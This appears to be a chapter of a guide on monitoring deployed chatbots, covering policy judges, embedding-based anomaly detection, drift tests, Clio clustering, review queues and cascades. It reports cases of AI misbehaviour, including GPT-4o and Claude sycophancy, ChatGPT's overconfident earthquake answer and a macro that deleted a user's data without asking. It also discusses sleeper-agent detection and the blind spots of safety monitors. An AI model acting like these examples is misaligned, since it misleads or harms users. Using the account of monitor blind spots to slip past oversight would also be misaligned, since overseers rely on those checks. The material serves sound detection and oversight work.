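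The same judge can give a different verdict if someone rewords the rule, changes a setting or runs the judge again. In Kazemi Rad and colleagues' test, raising gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its score by nine points. Zhang and colleagues found that more effort helped GPT-5.5, especially on the most complicated policies. A company therefore has to test which setting suits its own rules.

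Variation between runs matters most when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers break a rule, and the judge wrongly flags a random 1% of the others. Each run produces 99 false alarms, mostly on different answers. If the shop runs the judge three times and takes the majority verdict, only about three false alarms remain. As with votes among several judges, this doesn't remove mistakes shared by all the runs, such as a misreading of the rule.

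The shop can detect both problems by re-judging a fixed set of labelled conversations after every change of wording, setting or model. It will probably have to build that set itself. *BARRED* reports that only two of the 278 rules in an existing benchmark had at least 20 labelled dialogues and at least one violation.

Some violations are spread over many turns. One of those two rules requires a specific reply when a user has repeated the same message three times, so no single turn can show whether the chatbot complied. Confidential information can also leak in pieces. Suppose the shop forbids its assistant to reveal wholesale prices. Early in a conversation the assistant mentions that the shop adds 30% to what it pays for kettles, and ten turns later it gives a kettle's price as £39. Neither answer states the wholesale price, but the customer can work out that it is £30. A judge that sees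 the whole conversation might detect this. If the customer asked the two questions on different days, the judge would need both conversations, and some violations leave no trace in the text.

A company should judge each logged answer by the rules in force when the assistant gave it. If a shop banned advice on kettle repair from 1 June, an answer from May explaining how to replace a kettle's fuse was not a violation. The shop therefore has to keep every version of its policy, with the dates it applied, and store the version number with each verdict.

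The shop can also rescore old answers under the new rules, which makes months comparable. Here are some invented violation rates:

| | Under the rules then in force | Under the June rules |
|---|---|---|
| May answers | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| June answers | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The second column shows that almost all of the June increase comes from the new rule. A manager who saw only the first column would conclude that the assistant had become much worse. The comparison is fair only if the same judge scored both months, because a new judge can change the rate as much as a new rule can.

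Developers face the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks, so its count of violations can fall even if the model's answers stay the same. The shop can also test a draft rule before it takes effect by rescoring last month's log, then rewrite the rule if most of the answers it flags look harmless.

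## Finding anomalous answers and failures nobody defined in advance

Claim checkers, classifiers and policy judges look for faults that somebody has already described. A classifier with 14 categories returns 14 scores, and a new kind of failure may score low in every category. A policy judge will pass an answer that the shop's owner never thought to forbid, even if the answer would alarm the owner.

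OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had not tested specifically for this behaviour before release. Its other tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

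Anthropic used a classifier to detect sycophancy and found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. A company can also look for failures that nobody has named yet by searching for unusual answers, unexpected groups of similar conversations, and users who react badly.

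### Measuring how unusual an answer is

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses these vectors to look for unusual responses in three steps:

1. Average the vectors *e* of *N* normal responses to find their centre: *c* = (1/*N*) Σ *e*ᵢ
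2. Measure how far a new response lies from the centre: *d* = 1 − cos(*e*, *c*). The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way.
3. Compare that distance with the usual ones: *z* = (*d* − μ) / σ, where μ is the average distance of normal responses and σ is their standard deviation.

Here are some invented results for the kitchenware shop, with μ = 0.30 and σ = 0.08:

| Response | Distance | *z* | Bad? |
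|---|---|---|---|
| Correct delivery date | 0.26 | −0.5 | No |
| Returns period of 24 months instead of 12 | 0.32 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Correct first-aid advice for a scald | 0.62 | 4 | No |
| Long essay in Portuguese about a delivery | 0.78 | 6 | Yes |

If the shop flags everything above 3, it will find the essay but also the first-aid advice, which is unusual only because customers rarely ask about scalds. It will miss the wrong returns period, because changing one number in a sentence barely changes the vector. A mistake the assistant makes every day is even harder to find this way, since it becomes part of normal traffic.

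A single centre also works badly for a varied log, because the average of answers about deliveries, returns and repairs may resemble none of them. Local Outlier Factor instead compares how crowded the space is around a response with how crowded it is around its nearest neighbours. The shop could also compare each answer only with answers to similar questions, which would make the first-aid advice look normal once a few customers had asked for it.

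The sleeper-agent study set its threshold at the value with the best F1 score, which requires labelled examples of bad responses. No such examples exist for a failure that nobody has seen, so the shop would have to choose a threshold based on how many answers its staff can read. Computing power is a smaller problem, because at the study's speed of 8 milliseconds per text, a service could convert 50,000 answers in about seven minutes.

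### Comparing periods and model versions

Some failures are visible only across many answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began regularly mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. A single "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, but after the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A reward used to train the personality had favoured metaphors with creatures, and the habit then spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

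OpenAI counted words such as "goblin" only because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in its answers asked for them to be counted too. A company could instead compare the frequency of every word. But if it tests 50,000 words at the 1% significance level, about 500 will seem to have changed by chance. People would then have to decide which of the real changes matter. OpenAI found that the model's use of "raccoon" and "pigeon" was part of the same habit as "goblin", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

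Companies can track other features of answers, such as length, language or the share of refusals. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) names two standard tests for this: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous measurements and the Population Stability Index (PSI) for categories. For categories with shares *a* in the first period and *b* in the second, the formula is:

PSI = Σ (*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) ln(*b*ᵢ / *a*ᵢ)

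Suppose 70% of the shop's answers in March were short, 25% medium and 5% long, and the April shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The PSI is 0.067 + 0.009 + 0.208, or about 0.28. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large change.

The index does not show what caused the change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can start in the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, the feedback loop with users or the policy on refusals. The shop's answers may have grown longer because of a new model, or because customers in April asked harder questions. To tell which, the shop can send the same stored prompts and documents to both versions of the model. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) notes that detecting drift does not establish its consequences either, so somebody still has to read the longer answers.

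A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that repeatedly measures the probabilities a model gives to the first token of its reply and compares them over time. The researchers applied it to hundreds of model APIs and observed dozens of unexplained shifts. The test can detect a single step of extra training, so it will also pick up changes too small for any customer to notice.

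*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method meant to raise an alarm only for harmful changes. The method combines a few human labels with many labels from a model, which shortens the time to an alarm. But the paper's tests of language models used benchmark questions with known answers, so somebody had already defined what counted as an error.

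**Averages can hide a fault.** Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers, initially 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 but 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The first complaints looked like normal variation.

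Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters. Such a test is simple and would catch the second bug early, but not the first, which made answers worse without an obvious sign.

A similar problem recurred in spring 2026, when three changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, perform worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Specific reports from users eventually led Anthropic to the causes. Examining the output of each model, setting and server separately makes such faults easier to see, as the goblins were once OpenAI separated the Nerdy responses from the rest.

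### Grouping conversations with Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced a system that Anthropic uses to find patterns in conversations without having staff read them. It works as follows:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done.
2. An embedding model converts the answers into vectors, and a standard algorithm called k-means puts nearby vectors into groups.
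3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary, leaving out private details.
4. The system arranges the groups, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category for 94%, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The question in the first step affects which failures the groups can reveal. If the shop asks what each customer wanted, the forbidden refund promises will end up in a large group about faulty goods, alongside hundreds of correct answers. Asking what the assistant promised would group them together. The shop needs a question whose answer changes when something goes wrong, but it doesn't need a list of failures.

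Grouping conversations can also reveal problems that don't show up in any single one. Anthropic found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but they were part of a coordinated spam operation. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, because it could not foresee every way this might go wrong.

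Another use is to find errors in existing detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71). Where they differed, the researchers found that the classifiers raised false alarms on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison uses the model's scores as the reference, so it will not reveal faults that both the model and the classifiers miss.

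Clio is poor at finding rare failures. It normally discards small groups of conversations to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such summaries, gives groups of fewer than 50 conversations as an example. Anthropic drops this minimum for safety investigations, but k-means may still put a handful of strange conversations into a larger group whose title doesn't mention them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour is absent.

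Later researchers used Clio to look inside a category they had already defined. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort people's beliefs, judgments or actions. They found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When they used Clio to group the moderate and severe cases, they found that this potential came mostly from Claude agreeing too readily with what users already believed, for instance by answering "CONFIRMED" to claims of persecution. Claude rarely invented facts, so a detector for invented facts would have missed much of the problem.

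The groups also revealed a mistake in the classifier. It was supposed to find users who treated Claude as an authority, but it had also flagged people who made Claude call them "Master". The summaries were not always accurate, so an investigator should read some of the original conversations before acting, where privacy rules allow it.

### OpenAI's study of worsening sentiment

A user's reply may reveal a fault that the answer alone does not. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI applied this idea to past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. Judge models first looked for conversations in which the user's sentiment got worse. They then assessed whether ChatGPT's behavior might have caused this, explained what had gone wrong and quoted the evidence. Finally, models grouped the findings to identify common faults.

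In one conversation, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently described a much weaker earthquake somewhere else. When the user repeatedly questioned this, ChatGPT kept saying there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. The judge identified that the sources were out of date and that ChatGPT was far too confident given what the user had reported. A check that only compared the answer with the retrieved sources might have passed it, because ChatGPT was relying on them.

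Another user asked for an Excel macro, a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet, to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, without asking what the user meant or making a backup. The user ran it and reported that it had deleted all their data. The code worked as designed, so without the user's next message a reviewer would have struggled to notice the problem.

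The judges also reported a milder fault that showed only across several answers. ChatGPT had ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue, instead of taking the obvious next step.

OpenAI asked the judges to rate the severity of each fault from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the most severe). GPT-5's ratings were closer to those of human experts than o3's, and o3's were closer than o1's. The models ranked in the same order on F1 score. Letting a judge reason for longer also improved its severity ratings, but by less than using a stronger model did. The test set contained a higher proportion of failures than ordinary traffic does, so the judges' precision on a real log would probably be lower. Stronger models have appeared since, and if the trend has held, they should make better judges.

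To check the method, OpenAI compared the faults found in different versions of ChatGPT. Without being told what to expect, the judges reported that GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. Both findings matched what OpenAI already knew from users and its own tests. This is good evidence that the judges can find common faults, but weaker evidence that they can find rare ones.

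**Twice as likely.** Sheahan reports that conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. Reading those conversations is therefore more productive than reading others, but the doubling doesn't reveal what share of all violations they contain. Suppose sentiment worsens in a share *s* of conversations, and the violation rate is *v* in the others and 2*v* in these. The share of violating conversations in which sentiment worsened is:

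2*vs* / (2*vs* + *v*(1 − *s*)) = 2*s* / (1 + *s*)

| Conversations with worsening sentiment | Share of violating conversations among them |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 46% |

OpenAI did not publish *s*, the share of conversations with worsening sentiment. If *s* was 10%, a perfect judge that read all of these conversations would still miss 82% of the conversations with violations. Most of the conversations it read may also be free of violations. If 1% of the other conversations had violations, only 2% of those with worsening sentiment did.

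Some of the doubling may also come from the judges, because a judge that has just read a user's complaint may be more likely to find fault with the answer. The company could test this by hiding the user's later messages from the judge, but it would then probably miss cases like the Excel macro.

Users also get upset for reasons unrelated to the model. A customer whose kettle arrives broken will sound unhappy however well the assistant replies. Others get angry when a model correctly refuses a request. In one of OpenAI's cases, the judge flagged a user's messages as a sign of distress, but they were drafts asking somebody else for a gift card, possibly as part of a scam. ChatGPT should not have polished them, so the judge had found a real problem for the wrong reason.

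### Failures that users do not notice

Users often give little sign that an answer dissatisfied them. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. They tried to identify these answers from the user's next message. A small trained classifier reached an AUPRC (roughly the average precision over all thresholds) of 33.1%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. It scored 32.0% when it saw only ChatGPT's answer, so the user's reply added almost nothing.

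Saito and colleagues also treated dissatisfied messages as outliers. This worked much better when the software was also given the user's previous message, which raised the score of one Local Outlier Factor test from 20.0% to 32.8%. For example, one user asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop, then replied to the result with "SHORTER". But a sudden change can be harmless. When GPT-5.1 was given ChatGPT's answer as well as the reply, it misclassified a user's switch to another piece of code as dissatisfaction.

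Many users never react at all. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them:

| Sign of the failure in the user's messages | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Clear | 12% |
| Mixed | 9% |

In one common pattern, the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it. In another, the model answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked, and neither mentions the mismatch.

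These figures depend on a broad definition of failure. The most common label was "the walkaway", for a conversation that ends abruptly, but people also leave abruptly when they have what they need. 63% of the conversations had only one user message, so those users had no chance to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without any sign fell to 50%, and a sentiment search would still miss those.

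Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. Failure rates fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The lower failure rate is informative, but almost any failure would have been invisible in this set-up, because no user saw the new answers.

Users praise some harmful answers. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief. They were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, because these users often expressed regret. A search for unhappy users would therefore tend to find people who regretted sending a message but miss people who still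 believed in a conspiracy.

Praise can also come from people who wanted the model to break its rules. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that users of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat tended to praise a model for answering improper requests. Automatic detection of feedback was also unreliable. When GPT-4o-mini labeled every user message after the first, it caught only 36% of those that contained feedback.

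Skilled users are also more likely to complain. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users, compared with 22.1% among highly fluent users, who push back and refine their requests more often. If the shop corrects only the faults that customers react to, it will give the least help to the customers who are least able to spot a wrong answer.

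## Ranking logged outputs for human review

Detectors usually flag more answers than people can read. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag about 2,900 of 50,000 answers a day if 1% of the answers were bad. If one person can check 150 answers a day, checking all the flagged ones would take 20 people. A company with two reviewers has to choose which 300 to read.

Social networks have had the same problem for years. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the company no longer reviews reported posts simply in the order they arrive. It ranks them by how likely they are to break a rule, how much harm they could do and how fast they are spreading. A company can rank chatbot answers in much the same way.

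### Building the score

A simple score multiplies three numbers:

score = probability of a failure × severity × number of people exposed

If severity measures the harm to each person, the score is the harm the company should expect from the answer. Here are three invented answers from the kitchenware shop, with severity on a scale from 0 to 7:

| Answer | Probability | Severity | People exposed | Score |
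|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says a kettle comes in green | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Explains how to open the base of a kettle | 0.2 | 7 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Recommends mixing two cleaning products | 0.05 | 7 | 100 | 35 |

The cleaning tip is probably fine, but it ranks first by a wide margin because a mistake could seriously hurt many people. Sorting only by the probability of a mistake would put it last.

Views are the obvious measure of exposure on a social network. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) describes a rule that multiplies the probability of a violation by the post's views in the last period. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a measure, from research on Meta's system, that instead adds a constant to the predicted future views and multiplies the sum by severity. The constant keeps a very harmful post in the ranking even if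 hardly anyone is likely to see it.

Most chatbot answers have a single reader. An answer has more if the software stores and reuses it, if many customers ask the same question, or if the chatbot replies in public, as Grok does on X. The company has to decide whether to count people who have already read the answer. Counting them makes sense if staff can still send them a correction. Otherwise, a review can only protect future readers.

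**Errors that staff can fix.** Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that the score should also reflect how easily a reviewer can correct the answer (repairability) and how long the review takes. They multiply risk by repairability and impact, then divide by review time. They tested this on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of which were wrong. There was capacity to review 144 of them.

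Ranking by risk alone or by the fuller score filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. But a reviewer could correct only about 43 of the errors in the risk-ranked queue directly from the evidence, compared with about 102 in the queue ranked by the fuller score.

However, in one run the fuller score sent reviewers 93% of the wrong numbers but none of the 60 answers that overstated how widely a finding applied, because those are hard to correct. Overall, it left more of the severe errors unread than the risk ranking did. The test also favoured the fuller score somewhat, because the type of error largely determined both an answer's repairability score and whether a correction counted. Repairability is a sensible factor for wrong prices and dates, but using it to rank dangerous advice could do harm, because the shop needs to know about such advice even if nobody can immediately give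 the right answer.

### Calibrated probabilities

A detector can sort answers well and still give misleading probabilities. That matters little if the company only reads from the top of the detector's list, but it matters a lot once the probability is multiplied by severity and exposure. To check calibration, staff label a random selection of answers from each band of scores. They then compare the detector's average score in the band with the share that are really bad. The results might look like this:

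| Detector's score | Answers labelled | Average score | Bad answers | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.60 | 45 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 80 | 0.80 |

This detector is overconfident in every band. The simplest correction is to replace each score with the share of bad answers in its band. The cleaning tip's score then falls from 35 to 7, the repair advice falls from 1.4 to 0.7, and the kettle colour falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The cleaning tip still comes first, but the kettle colour now outranks the repair advice.

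A common summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, the average gap between score and observed share, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Here it is only 0.06, even though the scores in the lowest band are five times too high. The ranking depends on that ratio because the score is a product. The lowest band also needs the most labels. Even with 1,000 labels, finding ten bad answers is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

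The shop should check calibration separately for each category. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) examined whether agreement between two models indicated that they had sorted a patient's message correctly. Agreement was fairly reliable when both models recommended self-care, but unreliable when both recommended an urgent review by a clinician. The test set had only 26 emergencies, too few to learn much about the most serious category. A calibration table that pooled all the messages could look good simply because mild cases are common.

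### Severity is a value judgement

Labelling more answers will not show whether an electric shock is seven times as bad as a wrong colour or 700 times as bad. In *Hard Questions* (2018), Meta defined the total impact of harmful posts as their number of views multiplied by the impact of each view, but conceded that it could not numerically compare the impact of, say, terrorist propaganda and images of child sexual abuse. It could only sort harms into categories and decide which should have priority.

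The choice of severity numbers can change the order. With the original probabilities, the repair advice outranks the kettle colour only if its severity is above 4.5. OpenAI's judges also used a scale from 0 to 7 when they rated faults in ChatGPT conversations, but such ratings may show only that one fault is worse than another. Park and colleagues point out that the score can be read as expected harm only if the ratios between severity numbers are meaningful. A company that wants dangerous advice to count 100 times as much as a wrong colour should give them severities of 100 and 1.

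The shop should write down what each number means, with an example, and record who chose it and why. Otherwise a reviewer who sees dangerous advice ranked below many wrong prices can't tell whether somebody intended that order. The *draft consolidated version of u2u code* from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, similarly recommends that large or higher-risk services that host users' posts have a policy on which content to review first. The policy should consider how many people in the UK would encounter an item, how severe the harm could be, and how likely the item is to be illegal.

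### Separate queues

Even with sensible severity numbers, a common mild fault can crowd out a rare serious one. Suppose a service has 2,800 flags a day for factual errors, each with a score of 0.9, and five for dangerous advice, each with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 7, which gives a score of 0.7. Two people who read the top 300 flags each day will see only factual errors.

Serious categories can be this small. OpenAI's *strengthening chatgpt responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a service with 50,000 messages a day would receive about five such messages a day.

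Separate queues guarantee each category some attention. The service could divide its 300 daily reviews as follows:

| Queue | Flags a day | Reviewers | Deadline | Minimum share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2,800 | Staff who know the products and the shop's terms | Three days | 50% |
| Offensive text | 120 | Trained moderators | One day | 10% |
| Dangerous advice | 5 | A product-safety specialist | One hour | 10% |

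The minimum for dangerous advice is 30 reviews, enough to read all five flagged answers. The 25 unused reviews, along with the 30% not assigned to any queue, can go to the highest-scoring answers in the other queues. An answer that belongs in two queues should go first to the one with the shorter deadline.

Large companies already divide the work this way. According to OpenAI's *helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT conversations in which users plan to harm others go to a small team that can ban accounts. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may contact the police. It does not refer self-harm cases to the police, so the two kinds of conversation need different procedures. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* says that its software sends each post to people with the right language skills as well as the right expertise.

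Meeting one deadline makes it harder to meet others when the same people serve several queues or handle both urgent and routine cases. *QUEST* (2021), which describes a simulator for content moderation, reports that changing one setting in the ranking formula reduced missed deadlines but made posts that needed escalation wait longer. Ofcom advises services to set targets for both speed and accuracy. An accuracy target makes it harder for a team to meet its deadlines by reading carelessly.

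The best order can also reverse if software acts before a person reviews the output. In its draft, Ofcom tells services that automatically detect known images of child sexual abuse to prioritize matches that are more likely to be false positives. The software has already dealt with the clear cases, so reviewers are most useful for finding its mistakes. A chatbot company that automatically suspends users after certain flags has the same reason to check the doubtful suspensions first.

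### Cascades

The probabilities in the score must come from a detector, and the most accurate detectors often take too much compute to run on every answer. A cascade runs a low-compute classifier on the whole log and a more compute-intensive model only on the answers the classifier passes on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images. The system's first layer used little compute and rejected most of the images without the object, so the later layers had far fewer images to process.

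Suppose 500 of 50,000 answers are bad. The cheap classifier has 95% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and the judge model has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| | Answers the judge reads | Bad answers found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 50,000 | 400 | 990 | 29% |
| Cascade | 5,425 | 380 | 99 | 79% |

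The cascade needs about a ninth as many judgments as the judge alone. The classifier discards 25 bad answers, but the judge alone would have found only 20 of them. The cascade also raises far fewer false alarms, because a good answer is flagged only if both models get it wrong. In practice the models will make some of the same mistakes, so the gain in precision will be smaller.

How much a company saves depends on how many answers the small classifier can handle without a larger model. In *Filter-And-Refine* (2025), a system for platforms that receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day, a small model discards the low-risk videos and a large one examines the rest. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) instead sends the larger model the cases where its small classifier has low confidence. On a test of model responses, sending 35% of them to a model about 50 times larger gave an F1 score of 65.0 for unsafe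 content. Sending 58% raised the score to 70.2, but the saving is modest if more than half of the traffic still goes to the large model.

Companies that run their own models can use a first stage that needs much less compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), who ran a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, before a language-model classifier. Together, the two achieved most of the language model's performance with little more compute than the probe alone.

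A cascade can also run while people use a service. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* explains that the company sometimes runs its compute-intensive Safety Reasoner in the background, so that users get a quick answer and OpenAI can still intervene if the Safety Reasoner detects something unsafe.

OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) is a related method for choosing which data to use in safety evaluations. OpenAI describes it as combining logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify "high-value data for evaluation". A logistic classifier applies the same kind of formula as Iris Content Guard to each answer's embedding, so it can score millions of answers with little compute.

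The word "recursively" suggests repeated rounds. A basic search with these components could work like this:

1. Convert every logged answer into an embedding.
2. Have the reasoning model label a random sample.
3. Train a logistic classifier on the labels and use it to score the whole log.
4. Have the reasoning model label the answers with the highest scores.
5. Add the new labels to the training data and repeat from step 3.

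If a log contains a million answers and 1,000 of them are bad, a random sample of 5,000 will contain about five bad answers. If bad answers are 20 times as common among the 5,000 answers the classifier scores highest as in the whole log, reviewers will find about 100 in the next round, which provides many more examples for training the classifier. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 100,000 labels.

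Later rounds of this basic search tend to find answers that resemble the first five, so a kind of failure missing from the initial sample may never get a high score. Failures are also far more common among the labelled answers than in the log as a whole, so the company can't use the labelled answers to estimate the failure rate in ordinary traffic without weighting them.

### Measuring a ranking

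Two measures show how well a ranking uses a limited number of reviews, *k*:

- **Precision among the top *k*** is the share of the top *k* answers that are bad.
- **Recall at a review budget of *k*** is the share of all bad answers that appear among the top *k*.

Consider again the log of 10,000 answers in which a detector flagged 585 and caught 90 of the 100 bad ones. After the shop ranks the flags, the results might be:

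| Flags read | Bad answers found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 30% |
| 200 | 65 | 33% | 65% |
| 585 | 90 | 15% | 90% |

If staff had time to review 50 flags and picked them at random, they would find about eight bad answers, compared with 30 using the ranking. Ranking the flags almost quadruples the number found in the same time, without improving the detector. Even a perfect ranking could not exceed 50% recall with 50 reviews, because there are 100 bad answers.

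Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, reports recall at a fixed budget for numerical questions about company accounts. The model Qwen3-8B got 30% of the questions wrong, and reviewers could check 20% of its answers. The precision figures below follow from those two percentages and the recall:

| How the answers were ranked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's internal activity | 45% | 68% |
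| Classifier combining token probabilities and the model's verdict on its own answer | 38% | 57% |
| The model's verdict alone | 37% | 56% |
| Random order | 20% | 30% |

With 20% of the reviews, a perfect ranking would have found 66% of the errors, and the probe found about two thirds as many. A company can use such a probe only if it runs the model itself, and it would have to retrain the probe for each task. When Wang applied probes trained on one set of financial questions to another, their AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16.

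A wrong kettle colour and a dangerous repair tip count equally in both measures, so the shop should calculate them separately for each queue. It should also report how it estimated the total number of bad answers. If it counts only those its detectors flagged, recall at 200 reviews in the example rises from 65% to 72%, although the reviewers have found no more bad answers.

### Repeated answers and tired reviewers

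Chatbots often repeat their mistakes, and reviewers should not have to read the same one 100 times. For this reason, Meta uses software to handle identical reports together. The shop can group identical answers, show the reviewer one example and use the size of the group as the number of people exposed, so that larger groups rank higher.

Grouping answers that are similar but not identical is riskier. Embeddings barely distinguish a returns period of 12 months from one of 24, so a group may contain both right and wrong answers. The software should also compare numbers, dates and product names. Even identical answers can differ in accuracy. "Yes, you can still return it" may be true for one customer and false for another who ordered a month earlier. The shop can apply one verdict to the whole group only if the relevant facts and documents were also the same.

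Fewer repetitions should also make the work less tiring. A company can test whether fatigue affects its reviewers by mixing in answers with known verdicts and comparing accuracy at the start and end of a shift. This uses some of the review budget, but it shows whether a drop in the failure rate might come from reviewers missing more failures.

### The feedback loop

Companies often retrain their detectors on reviewers' verdicts, and Meta does this with every decision its reviewers make. But reviewers mostly see what the current detectors and ranking select. In the moderation model of *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, for example, the system learns a post's true severity only if a person reviews it.

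Suppose the shop's detector gives low scores to answers about induction hobs because its training data contained few mistakes about them. The assistant starts telling customers, wrongly, that a plain copper pan will work on an induction hob. Nobody reviews these answers, so the next version of the detector has no examples to learn from and gives them low scores again. If the shop treats every unread answer as good during retraining, the problem gets worse, because the detector is then trained to classify the mistake as correct.

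Meanwhile, the shop's statistics may look better. Precision in the queue rises as the detector gets better at finding familiar mistakes, and recall looks high if the shop counts only the failures it knows about.

To find such blind spots, the shop can set aside some reviews for a random sample of the answers that no detector flagged, say 20 a day, or 600 a month. If one in 200 unflagged answers contained the copper-pan mistake, the sample would include about three of them each month. The shop could then search the whole log for similar answers and add them to the training data. Reviewers should not know which answers come from the sample, because they may read less carefully if they expect to find nothing wrong.

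A random sample will contain few answers in rare languages or about rare products. The shop can add extra answers from these groups, as long as it records each answer's chance of selection so that it can calculate unbiased rates later. It will still usually miss very rare failures. A fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 unflagged answers has only about a 6% chance of appearing among the 600 the shop checks in a month.

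## Estimating how often failures occur

Ranking helps reviewers find failures, but a company may also want to know what share of all its answers are bad. The number of flags doesn't measure that share. In the log of 10,000 answers, 100 were bad, but the detector flagged 585. Staff who read the top 200 flags confirmed 65 failures. A lower threshold would have produced more flags, but the number of bad answers would still have been 100.

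Complaints are also a poor guide to how often failures occur. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found that confirmed user reports on the social network Pinterest correlate only weakly with the share of what people see there that is forbidden (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

The simplest sound method is to label a random sample. If *n* random answers contain a share *p* of bad ones, the 95% margin of error is about:

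1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

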